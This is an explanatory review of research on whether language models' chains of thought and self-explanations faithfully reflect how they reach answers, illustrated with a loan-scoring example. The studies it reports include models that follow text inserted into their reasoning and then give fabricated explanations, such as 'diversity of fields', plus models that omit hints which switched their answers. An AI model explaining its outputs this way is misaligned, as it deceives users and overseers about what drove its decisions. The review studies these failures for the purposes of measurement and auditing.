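In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add two three-digit numbers in written steps, and changed a digit in one step. The next number changed to match only 39.3% of the time. Even when they altered the final sum, which the model only had to copy, it gave the altered sum about half the time and the original sum otherwise. The researchers infer that when it gave the original sum, it had already computed the answer without the written reasoning. But it could also have recovered that sum from the earlier steps, which were still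 in the text.

They then let the model continue freely and labeled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3% of them, the model openly corrected the error, for example by writing "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212." It followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer by working around the error or ignoring it. Looking only at final answers would have suggested that the reasoning hardly mattered, although the model was clearly reading it.

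A further experiment suggests that editing the written reasoning changes how the model works. Kang and colleagues changed the model's internal activations for one of the addition steps, rather than the written digit. Changes in the middle layers usually produced the altered sum, while changes in earlier or later layers usually left the original. They suggest that early layers detect inconsistencies, so a change made after that stage goes undetected. If so, experiments that edit the text underestimate how much the model normally uses its reasoning.

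Models sometimes correct an error without showing the correction in their written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 study, calls this hidden self-correction. It plants errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" and checks both the later reasoning and the final answer. But it can be hard to tell whether a model corrected an error or ignored it. When Jia and Mu reclassified the replies that had not ended in a wrong answer, the share labeled as silently ignoring the edit ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the labeling model.

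Models are much worse at detecting edits that don't introduce an obvious error. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) deleted half of a model's reasoning, added an irrelevant step, paraphrased the text, or replaced it with another model's reasoning on the same problem. Four large open models detected these changes only slightly more often than chance when warned that someone might have edited the text, and no more often than chance without the warning.

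The repairs that Kang and colleagues saw were therefore probably responses to wrong arithmetic, not to signs of tampering. The lender can make such repairs less likely by using sound reasoning that the model wrote about a similar applicant. If the score still doesn't change, repair is a less likely explanation, though that reasoning may conflict with the application.

### How much of an effect passes through the text

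Replacing the reasoning also makes it possible to separate the application's direct effect on the score from its effect through the reasoning. Suppose another applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $600 of it toward debts, and gets an average score of 40. The lender changes the debt payments on the form to $1,600, and the average rises to 60. The increase may come directly from the new figures, or from new reasoning in which debts take 40 percent of income instead of 15.

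Mediation analysis estimates the size of each part. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies it to chains of thought. The lender collects, say, 50 samples of reasoning for each version of the application and cuts each sample off before the score. It then gives the model the high-debt application with the low-debt reasoning already in place and asks for the score. Suppose these scores average 52.

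- Direct effect: 52 − 40 = 12 points, because only the application changed.
- Effect through the text: 60 − 52 = 8 points, because only the reasoning changed.

So 12 of the 20 points bypass the text and 8 pass through it. But the lender could also have changed the reasoning first and the application second. The result then depends on a fourth average, for the low-debt application with the high-debt reasoning. Suppose it is 44:

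| | Low-debt reasoning | High-debt reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low-debt application | 40 | 44 |
| High-debt application | 52 | 60 |

In this order, the text accounts for only 4 points (44 − 40) and the direct route for 16 (60 − 44). The high-debt reasoning adds 4 points when the form shows low debt and 8 when it shows high debt, perhaps because the model gives more weight to a sentence about heavy debt when the form confirms it. The extra 4 points appear only when both changes are made, so they count toward whichever change comes second. The lender can report both splits or average them, as SHAP values do, which gives 6 points through the text and 14 directly. If the fourth average had been 48 instead of 44, both orders would have given 8 points through the text and 12 directly.

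These figures may understate how much the reasoning normally affects the rating. The two mixed cases pair a form with reasoning that contradicts it, and the model may detect the contradiction and base its rating on the form.

An explanation can be faithful even when the direct effect is large. If it gives debt as the main reason, it also describes the 12 direct points correctly. An effect can also pass through the text without the text mentioning its source, as when the applicant's age leads the model to write "limited credit history". Zaman and Srivastava found such effects with hints that the reasoning did not mention.

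Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that in two small distilled models, reasoning that never acknowledged a misleading cue often still raised the model's confidence in the answer the cue suggested. In models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence in that answer was often high from the start and stayed high, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

This method only works if the lender can write the start of the model's reasoning. As Napa and colleagues point out, the leading commercial models don't allow this, so a lender that uses one can't separate the two routes this way.

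### Reasoning that a model follows and then disowns

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (March 2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues tested whether models would admit to following text inserted into their thinking. They asked three open reasoning models for 50 kinds of top-five list, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models nearly always included a particular item in each list, such as Albert Einstein among the scientists.

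The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's thinking, telling it to leave the item out. Some versions gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. After each list, they asked the model why the item was missing. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The table shows how often the models still listed the item and how often they disclosed the reason. Normally, they listed the item more than 99% of the time.

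| Model | Listed, mild reason | Listed, extreme reason | Disclosed, mild reason | Disclosed, extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted text clearly changed the lists, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned the extreme reason. They usually gave a made-up criterion instead, such as diversity of fields. Some replies described the inserted text accurately, so the models evidently had access to it when they answered.

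The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low. The researchers report follow-up answers for all 30,000 lists with inserted text, which would include lists that still contained the item. After a mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of lists. If all its disclosures concerned those lists, the disclosure rate among them was about 63% rather than 35%. For the extreme reason, the same correction gives a rate of only about 7%.

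The setup may also have encouraged secrecy. In one case study, the system prompt told DeepSeek-R1 that its thinking was private and that users could not see it without permission. A model might also avoid repeating hateful language for reasons unrelated to honesty. And the inserted sentences were commands to omit an item, which may influence a model more than an ordinary remark about an applicant's debts.

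Even so, the experiment shows that a text can determine a model's output and that the model can then explain that output differently. This could matter wherever a provider hides the model's thinking. A hidden sentence such as "applicants this young are unreliable" could raise the loan score, while the visible justification mentions only missed payments and debt. Asking the model afterward why it gave a 72 would not reliably reveal that sentence.

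### Does the score fit its explanation?

Even when the reasoning affects the score, the model still has to convert that reasoning into a number. A researcher can check this step by giving the explanation and the score to an auditor, either a person or a second model, and asking whether the explanation supports the score.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that judged medical and scientific answers against set criteria. Each model wrote a critique and gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, and a larger model decided whether the critique supported the result. True-or-false verdicts matched their critiques better than ratings did in seven of eight settings. This makes sense because a critique that notes one serious flaw clearly supports "false" but could fit either a 3 or a 5.

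*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), the Prophet Arena study, applied a similar check to probabilities. Models forecast real events from news reports and betting-market prices. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored, from 1 to 5, how well each model had translated its reasoning into its final probabilities. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting averaged 3.97, Claude Sonnet 4 3.39, and Llama 4 Maverick 2.14. Human raters scored 170 of the forecasts, and their scores differed from Claude's by 0.37 points on average, so the gap between GPT-5 and Llama is unlikely to be just scoring error.

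One of the study's examples shows how loosely a model's written reasons can determine its number. Before a soccer match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, the market gave Madrid about a 74% chance of winning. GPT-4o gave 70%, saying that Madrid's lineup problems made a draw more likely. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same information and gave 79%, arguing that an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer outweighed those problems. Each explanation fits its own forecast, but both models had seen the market price, and neither explanation shows how different the forecast would have been without it.

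Yang and colleagues also compared forecasts with and without a prompt that made models set out their reasoning in detail. The average squared error changed by less than 0.02 for every model, and they suggest that the detailed reasoning served mainly as a structured summary. That may be right, but the average error could also have stayed nearly the same if some forecasts improved while others got worse.

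A score can fit its explanation even when the explanation is unfaithful. In seven of eight settings, Zhang and colleagues' judge models wrote critiques that were more consistent with their verdicts when they gave the verdict first. The better fit must come from the model writing a critique to suit a decision it had already made.

An auditor would probably also accept the three loan sentences with either a 66 or a 72, even if the applicant's age alone caused the difference. A mismatch between the reasoning and the score is more informative. If the reasoning called the applicant a safe borrower and the score was still 72, the lender would know that the stated reasons didn't account for the score.

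## Can a reader use the explanation to predict other ratings?

A reader can test an explanation on other applications, while an auditor compares it only with the score that came with it. If the three sentences about the loan describe what the model does, someone who has read them should be better at guessing the model's score for a similar applicant, such as one with the same debts but no missed payments.

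Researchers call this simulatability, because the reader tries to simulate the model. An explanation is informative if people who read it predict the model's answers on similar cases better than people who don't. The comparison is needed because anyone who knows a little about lending can guess many of the answers without the explanation.

A convincing explanation may not help a reader predict a model's other ratings. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found no correlation between how plausible explanations were and how well they helped people predict a model's other answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that rewriting explanations in more fluent prose did not necessarily make them more useful for prediction.

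### Measuring the gain

Suppose readers see a loan application, the model's yes-or-no decision and a slightly different application. They guess the second decision correctly 70% of the time. Other readers also see the model's explanation of the first decision, and guess correctly 79% of the time. The normalized simulatability gain divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

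Here the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations eliminated 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. If readers had started at 90%, the same nine-point improvement would have given a gain of 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90. The measure is unstable when the answers are easy to guess, because a small change in accuracy produces a large change in the gain.

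### Eighteen models, seven datasets

Mayne, Kang and colleagues introduced this formula in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026). They tested 18 models on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, personal income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

They used 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset, or 7,000 in total. Outside the moral dilemmas, each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two features. The model gave a yes or no for both records and explained its first answer. Five other models then acted as readers. They saw both records and the first answer, and predicted the second answer with and without the explanation. The table shows the results for five of the 18 models.

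| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five readers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models had higher gains within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

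Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, but the actual gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, such a reader would have reached 91.0%.

The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

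#### Misleading explanations

The last column of the table shows how often all five readers were wrong after seeing the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading and report a rate of 5% to 15% across models. But an explanation can meet this definition even if the readers would have been wrong without it, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

The researchers also checked which features were associated with misleading explanations. On breast cancer, all five readers were wrong 1.83 times as often when the two records differed in radiation therapy as when they didn't. On income, the ratio was about 1.4 or 1.6 for education (the paper gives both figures) and about 1.0 for race, sex and age. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant features, and are not systematically hiding social bias. However,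 a ratio of 1.0 for sex means only that explanations misled readers as often when sex differed as when other features did, so they may still have concealed its influence in some cases.

A feature's importance doesn't explain the pattern either. The degree of malignancy changed the breast cancer predictions more than any other feature, but differences in malignancy did not make misleading explanations more common.

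#### Short explanations and long reasoning

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers could compare the explanations written for users with the models' full chains of thought. The explanations helped readers more, although they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. The prompt had asked for important features in the explanation but not in the chain of thought, and readers may have had trouble finding them in the longer text. A lender whose provider hides the reasoning may therefore lose little when predicting other ratings. The hidden reasoning could still contain influences that the explanation leaves out, as it did in the hint experiments.

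### Where the gain comes from

An explanation could help readers without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

Other models' explanations therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Much of that benefit may come from general knowledge about heart disease or income that any capable model could have written down. Or the models may use similar criteria, in which case one model's explanation also describes another's decision. The few extra points from a model's own explanations are better evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to observe some of their own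 reasoning, or may have learned facts about their own behavior during training.

Some of the gain came from correcting the readers' tendency to expect changes that didn't happen. Without explanations, they expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases in which it stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. A warning that small differences often don't matter might have achieved some of this improvement.

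The result also depends on the reader. The two strongest readers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The normalized gain was just under a quarter for the stronger readers and about a third for the others. An experienced loan officer would probably learn less from an explanation than a new officer would.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested human readers as well. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then guessed how the model would answer a related question. Explanations improved their guesses. When language models were the readers, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as chains of thought. This suggests that an explanation can be informative about an answer without having contributed to it.

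#### Readers who solve the task themselves

A language model acting as the reader can ignore the explanation and judge the case itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found signs of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), where models of up to 15 billion parameters predicted the output of text classifiers. The classifiers had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a reader that always chose the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, readers scored above 70% without seeing any examples or explanations. They had evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers, and adding explanations changed their predictions little.

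Hiding the category names created another problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then simply revealed which category each neutral label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an uninformative explanation as a check, using several readers, and testing more cases in which the model was wrong.

For a lender, this means choosing applications whose scores would surprise a typical reader. All readers should also see the original score, because otherwise an explanation could seem useful just by hinting at it. The 18-model study took this second precaution by always showing the original answer.

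### From yes or no to a score

The 18-model study tested only yes-or-no answers and sorted numerical features into ranges, such as ages 50 to 59. It therefore can't show whether explanations help readers predict that a score will fall from 72 to 60, or that debts of 43 percent of income count for more than debts of 35 percent. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) changed the features that eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models cited as reasons, but it also recorded only whether the output changed, not by how much.

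The formula can be adapted to scores by replacing accuracy with squared error:

gain = 1 − (sum of squared errors with explanation) / (sum of squared errors without)

This measure is an adaptation and is not established for risk ratings. The table applies it to invented guesses about the applicant who scored 72. In this example, every reader knows her original application and score.

| Change to the application | Model's average score | Guess without explanation | Guess with explanation |
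|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 52 | 60 | 50 |
| Hardly any debt | 57 | 62 | 60 |
| Brand-new job | 75 | 80 | 77 |
| Age 49 instead of 29 | 66 | 70 | 72 |

Without the explanation, the squared errors are 64 + 25 + 25 + 16 = 130. With it, they are 4 + 9 + 4 + 36 = 53. The gain is 1 − 53/130, or about 0.59. The explanation improved three guesses but made the one about age worse, because it didn't mention age and readers assumed age had no effect. The lender should look at the errors for each factor as well as the total.

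The lender also needs to average the model's scores over many runs. If single scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, using one score per application would add about 16 to each squared error. The sums of squared errors would become roughly 194 and 117, and the gain would appear to be only 0.40. Every run should use the same prompt, including the request for reasons, because that request may change the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

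Two earlier studies measured errors in predicting numbers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people guess the apartment prices that a simple statistical model would predict, and recorded how far each guess was from the model's price. People guessed best when the model used only two features and they could see its formula.

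*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested how well GPT-4 could predict the probability that a language model would answer yes. One measure was the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual probabilities. On average, GPT-4 predicted no better with any type of explanation, including the models' own, than with none. The two models tested, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were small and old by current standards. GPT-4 also saw the model's probabilities for ten similar questions, which may have left less for explanations to add, while readers in the 18-model study saw only one earlier answer.

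### What would have to change?

A refused applicant may ask what income would have been enough. An answer that her score would fall to 50 at $4,500 a month is a prediction about another application. The lender can check it by changing the income and resubmitting the form. If the average score at $4,500 is 61, the prediction is false. An answer of $20,000 might well be true, but she would learn almost nothing from it about where the limit is.

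Models tend to make one of these two mistakes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, and the researchers collected a prediction for every possible combination, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer.

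When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. All of o3's changes worked, but they overshot by an average of 16% of the possible range on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. To make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases.

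When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest working change only 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

The researchers then looked for the cause of these failures. Of Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes on income, 91.4% also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt, so unstable predictions weren't the main problem. The reasoning models could compare the sizes of changes almost perfectly. But in 30 chains of thought from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no attempt to predict what the model itself would answer. Telling the model to make this prediction raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

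Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got more encouraging results with text. Ten open models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, whereas the seven models in the earlier study showed no clear link between general ability and success. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can reverse its classification of a review by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", but it needs to know an exact threshold to name the income at which a loan score reaches 50.

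Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking models to identify the key evidence first made their edits look more like human reasoning but did not make them more faithful. The edits reversed the models' answers less often.

#### Checking the claim

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models to propose changes to the input that would reverse their predictions. On three classification tasks, the changes did not always work. The researchers then had the model propose many changes and kept only those that reversed the prediction when tested. On average, this was 16 times faster than computing SHAP values. The method is reliable because each change is tested, so it works even if the model knows little about itself.

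The lender should test each change in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that a model's answer to the changed case can depend heavily on whether the conversation still contains its original answer and the request for a change.

For a single number such as income, the lender can find the limit without the model's suggestion. It can try an income in the middle of a range, see whether the average score is above or below 50, and repeat with the half that contains the limit. If the score falls steadily as income rises, seven steps narrow a range of $12,800 to $100. The lender can then calculate how many dollars the model's claim was off by, which is more informative than whether it was right or wrong.

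### Does the explanation contain enough?

Readers usually have the original application as well as the explanation. A stricter test is whether the explanation alone contains enough information to account for the output. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) call this sufficiency and introduce a way to measure it in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*.

They give the model its own explanation and ask it to write other inputs that could have led to the same explanation. They then run the model on those inputs and compare its outputs with the original output. In the loan example, the model would write new applications to fit the three sentences. If their scores clustered around 72, the sentences would be sufficient to predict the score. If the scores ranged from 55 to 85, something the sentences leave out must also affect the score.

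Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the output can vary under the same explanation, that explanation may be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose the model gives the same explanation for a 29-year-old it rates 72 and a 49-year-old it rates 66. The explanation could be sufficient for a lender whose customers are all in their late twenties, but not for one that serves all ages.

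Letting the model write the inputs should make the test easier, because the model can fill in missing details with its own assumptions. Explanations were still generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all. An explanation can be entirely true and still fail the test if, like the loan sentences, it fits many different scores. For ratings, the width of the range of scores that fit the explanation is therefore more useful than a pass or fail.

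### Predicting without describing the process

An explanation may help readers predict a model's answers even if it is wrong about how the model reached them. Suppose a model relies on age, but its justification cites a short credit history. Readers who believe the justification will still predict most scores fairly well, because younger applicants tend to have shorter credit histories. Their mistake appears only when age changes without credit history, or the reverse. The 18-model study drew its records from real data, so they were realistic but may rarely separate factors that usually go together. A lender should add cases that do, such as a 49-year-old with a short credit history.

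Conversely, a faithful explanation can fail to improve a reader's predictions. A loan officer already expects missed payments to raise the score, so a true sentence about them doesn't help the officer predict other ratings. Mills and colleagues argue that a completely faithful and complete explanation must allow accurate prediction, but the reader's predictions may be no more accurate than they would be without it.

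How serious the objection is depends on what the lender wants to know. A lender who wants to know which factors change the score, and by how much, needs only an explanation that predicts the effect of every change, including unusual ones. But good predictions are only indirect evidence of the steps the model went through, so a lender who wants to know those steps would need the probes or edits to the reasoning described earlier.

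Being able to predict a model also doesn't ensure that people will notice its mistakes. In one experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The statistical model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, that difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout.

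## Why do tests of the same model disagree?

Tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a model can pass one and fail another. Even the same kind of test can give very different results for the same model. Researchers have reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges the hints that change its answers 39%, 74.8% or 94.8% of the time. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined how much of such a spread comes from the rule for what counts as an acknowledgment.

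### What counts as a mention

Young applied three rules to the same 10,276 answers influenced by hints, from twelve open models. The simplest rule was a search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second added a vote by three language models on the texts where the search had found nothing. For the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of texts that passed each rule.

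| Rule | DeepSeek-R1 | All twelve models | All models, suggested answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.6% | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search plus panel | 94.8% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The 20-point gap between 94.8% and 74.8% comes entirely from the counting rule, because both figures describe the same 1,193 replies. The remaining 36 points, down to Anthropic's 39%, are harder to explain because Anthropic used a different prompt, a different version of the model and its own Sonnet-based judge, and nobody has changed these one at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites another figure for DeepSeek-R1, 59%, from Chua and Evans. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the way a hint reaches the model can also change the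 result.

The rules differ most on hints that suggest an answer. A model might write that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet does not, because the text presents the analysis as the reason. Of the 2,034 texts with this kind of hint, 883 passed the keyword-and-panel rule but failed Sonnet's, while only 2 passed Sonnet's but failed the keyword-and-panel rule.

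Sonnet's reading is closer to what faithfulness means. All of these answers had switched to match the hint, so the model probably chose B because of the professor, even though it credited "careful analysis". It named the real influence and then denied that it had any effect. But Sonnet wasn't always stricter. It sometimes counted a phrase as vague as "expected format" as a reference to a hint in the question's metadata. Young had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which rule makes fewer mistakes.

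The choice of rule also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the keyword-and-panel rule and seventh under Sonnet's, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A rule can be loose even when a language model is the judge. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to look for "any reference to a professor, academic authority, or Stanford affiliation".

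The lender would face the same choice when counting mentions of age. In the lender's omission test, five of the 50 justifications gave age as a reason for the score. If another 20 state that the applicant is 29 without giving it as a reason, counting any mention would cut the omission rate from 90% to 50%.

### Four requirements

More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what an explanation must do to be faithful. Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to have all four properties in the table, which gives an example of how the loan reasoning could lack each one.

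| Requirement | Meaning | A failure in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | The stated steps affect the answer | Reversing the sentence about job tenure leaves the score at 72 |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | A loan officer's remark produced the score, and the sentences only justify it |
| Completeness | The text discloses every critical cause | Age adds six points, and the text omits it |
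| Soundness | The reasoning meets standards such as logical correctness | The text concludes that heavy debt makes the loan safer |

They don't expect a text to describe every internal computation. They list soundness as necessary but also call it "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly. A faithful account of bad reasoning would have to be unsound, so soundness is better treated as separate from faithfulness.

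To meet the requirements, the stated reasons must do more than match the actual basis for the rating. An after-the-fact explanation would fail on causal relevance and causal dependence even if it listed the right factors in the right order.

The best argument for such a high standard is that people rely on these texts to find factors that should not have mattered. An accurate account of missed payments doesn't help a compliance officer who is checking the loan justification for age discrimination, and the officer can't tell which justifications have left something out. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 217 relied on the text being a true account of the model's computation. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did.

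### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava replied in December 2025 to an earlier version of this argument. They argue that any short explanation leaves out most of what influenced an answer, so a missing hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete. A hint test checks for only one factor, which the researcher chose, so an explanation could pass by mentioning the hint even if everything else in it is wrong. They also warn that training models to pass the test may teach them to mention hints without making them more open about real influences.

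The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues describe some omissions, such as an unmentioned mental shortcut in arithmetic, as "lossy, not false", and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They differ mainly over omitted hints. Barez and colleagues make the stronger case that these omissions are important, because a hint that switches the answer is a critical cause by any reasonable standard and could be mentioned in one sentence. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving it out doesn't make the other sentences false.

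They support their case with three kinds of evidence, of which one is convincing.

#### Hints that act through the text

When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, some researchers infer that the hint bypassed the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), for example, treats an unmentioned hint as a typical case of a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested this inference with mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. On three small open models, reasoning that never mentioned a professor's suggestion still made the suggested answer more likely. The direct effect was usually larger for hints in metadata, while the effect through the reasoning was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option.

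This shows, at least for the models tested, that reasoning may have affected the answer even if it never mentions the hint. It doesn't show that the reasoning was honest, because the text can carry the hint's influence by arguing for the suggested answer on other grounds, which would mislead a reader.

#### Passing other tests

Zaman and Srivastava ran two other tests on the flagged texts. The first replaced the reasoning with three dots, and a text passed if the answer changed. More than 20% of flagged texts passed in many settings, and up to 60% did for Llama-3.2-3B. The second retrained the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and a text passed if unlearning any single step changed the answer the model gave without reasoning. At least half of Llama-3.2-3B's testable texts passed.

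Both tests measure whether the content of the text matters to the answer, not whether the text gives the real reasons, so passing them doesn't make up for failing to mention the hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a further problem with the unlearning test. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the result substantially.

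*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared a standard measure of faithfulness with human judgments. The measure is how much the answer's probability changes when reasoning steps are deleted, and a larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful text. But when a text that people had labeled faithful was paired with one labeled unfaithful, the faithful text scored higher only about 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

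They suggest that a model that has solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing, whereas a model defending an answer it could not have reached needs every step. If so, the lender could delete an accurate sentence about missed payments and still get a 72, because the model can still read about them in the application. The human labels are also uncertain because the annotators couldn't observe the models' computation.

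#### Larger budgets

The third piece of evidence is that models mention hints more often, "up to 90%" in some settings, when they have a larger budget, meaning more attempts at each question. The researchers sampled many replies to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of a given number would mention the hint. With 16 attempts, that chance was nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B when the hint was a professor's suggestion. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and more attempts made little difference for the other two kinds of hint.

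If each reply has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

So a test can produce a figure near 90% even when the model omits the hint from 87% of its replies. Someone who receives a single justification would usually not see the hint mentioned.

The experiment shows that some models can mention a hint they usually omit, but not why they omit it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with more attempts favors incompleteness over occasional honesty, but the chance of at least one mention can't fall as attempts are added, whatever the cause. They also point out that the curves stayed flat for some hints, but very low mention rates would produce flat curves too. Errors by their automated judge add further doubt. According to their own annotations, 64% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did not mention it, and it missed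 most of the texts that did.

### Tests that barely agree

Even tests that all examine the link between reasoning and answer agree only weakly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared a new measure, based on a model's internal features, with several existing ones on logic questions and found rank correlations of about 0.10 to 0.30. The comparison was small and used one 8-billion-parameter model, but its results don't support treating the measures as interchangeable.

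Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do better on one faithfulness measure and checked whether the others improved. Among four measures based on editing the reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. If the measures were unrelated, about 36 would improve by chance. Training on the unlearning measure improved the other measures more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

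Some of the disagreement comes from the tests' design. A model should change its answer when someone inserts a mistake into its reasoning, but keep it when someone paraphrases the reasoning. A model that becomes more sensitive to every edit will improve on the first test and get worse on the second. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend so much on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

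### One justification, three results

Suppose the loan justification passes the weighting and prediction tests but fails the omission test. Changing one detail of the application at a time confirms the stated directions and order, and readers who see the justification predict other scores better than readers who don't. But age moves the score by six points, and most justifications don't give it as a reason.

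| Test | Result | What a reader can believe | What a reader can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Pass | For applications like this one, missed payments matter most, then debt, then tenure | That nothing else matters |
| Prediction | Pass | The text helps people guess other scores, on average | That it helps with every factor |
| Omission | Fail | Age affects the score, and the text usually doesn't say so | That the stated reasons are false, or that the model hid age deliberately |

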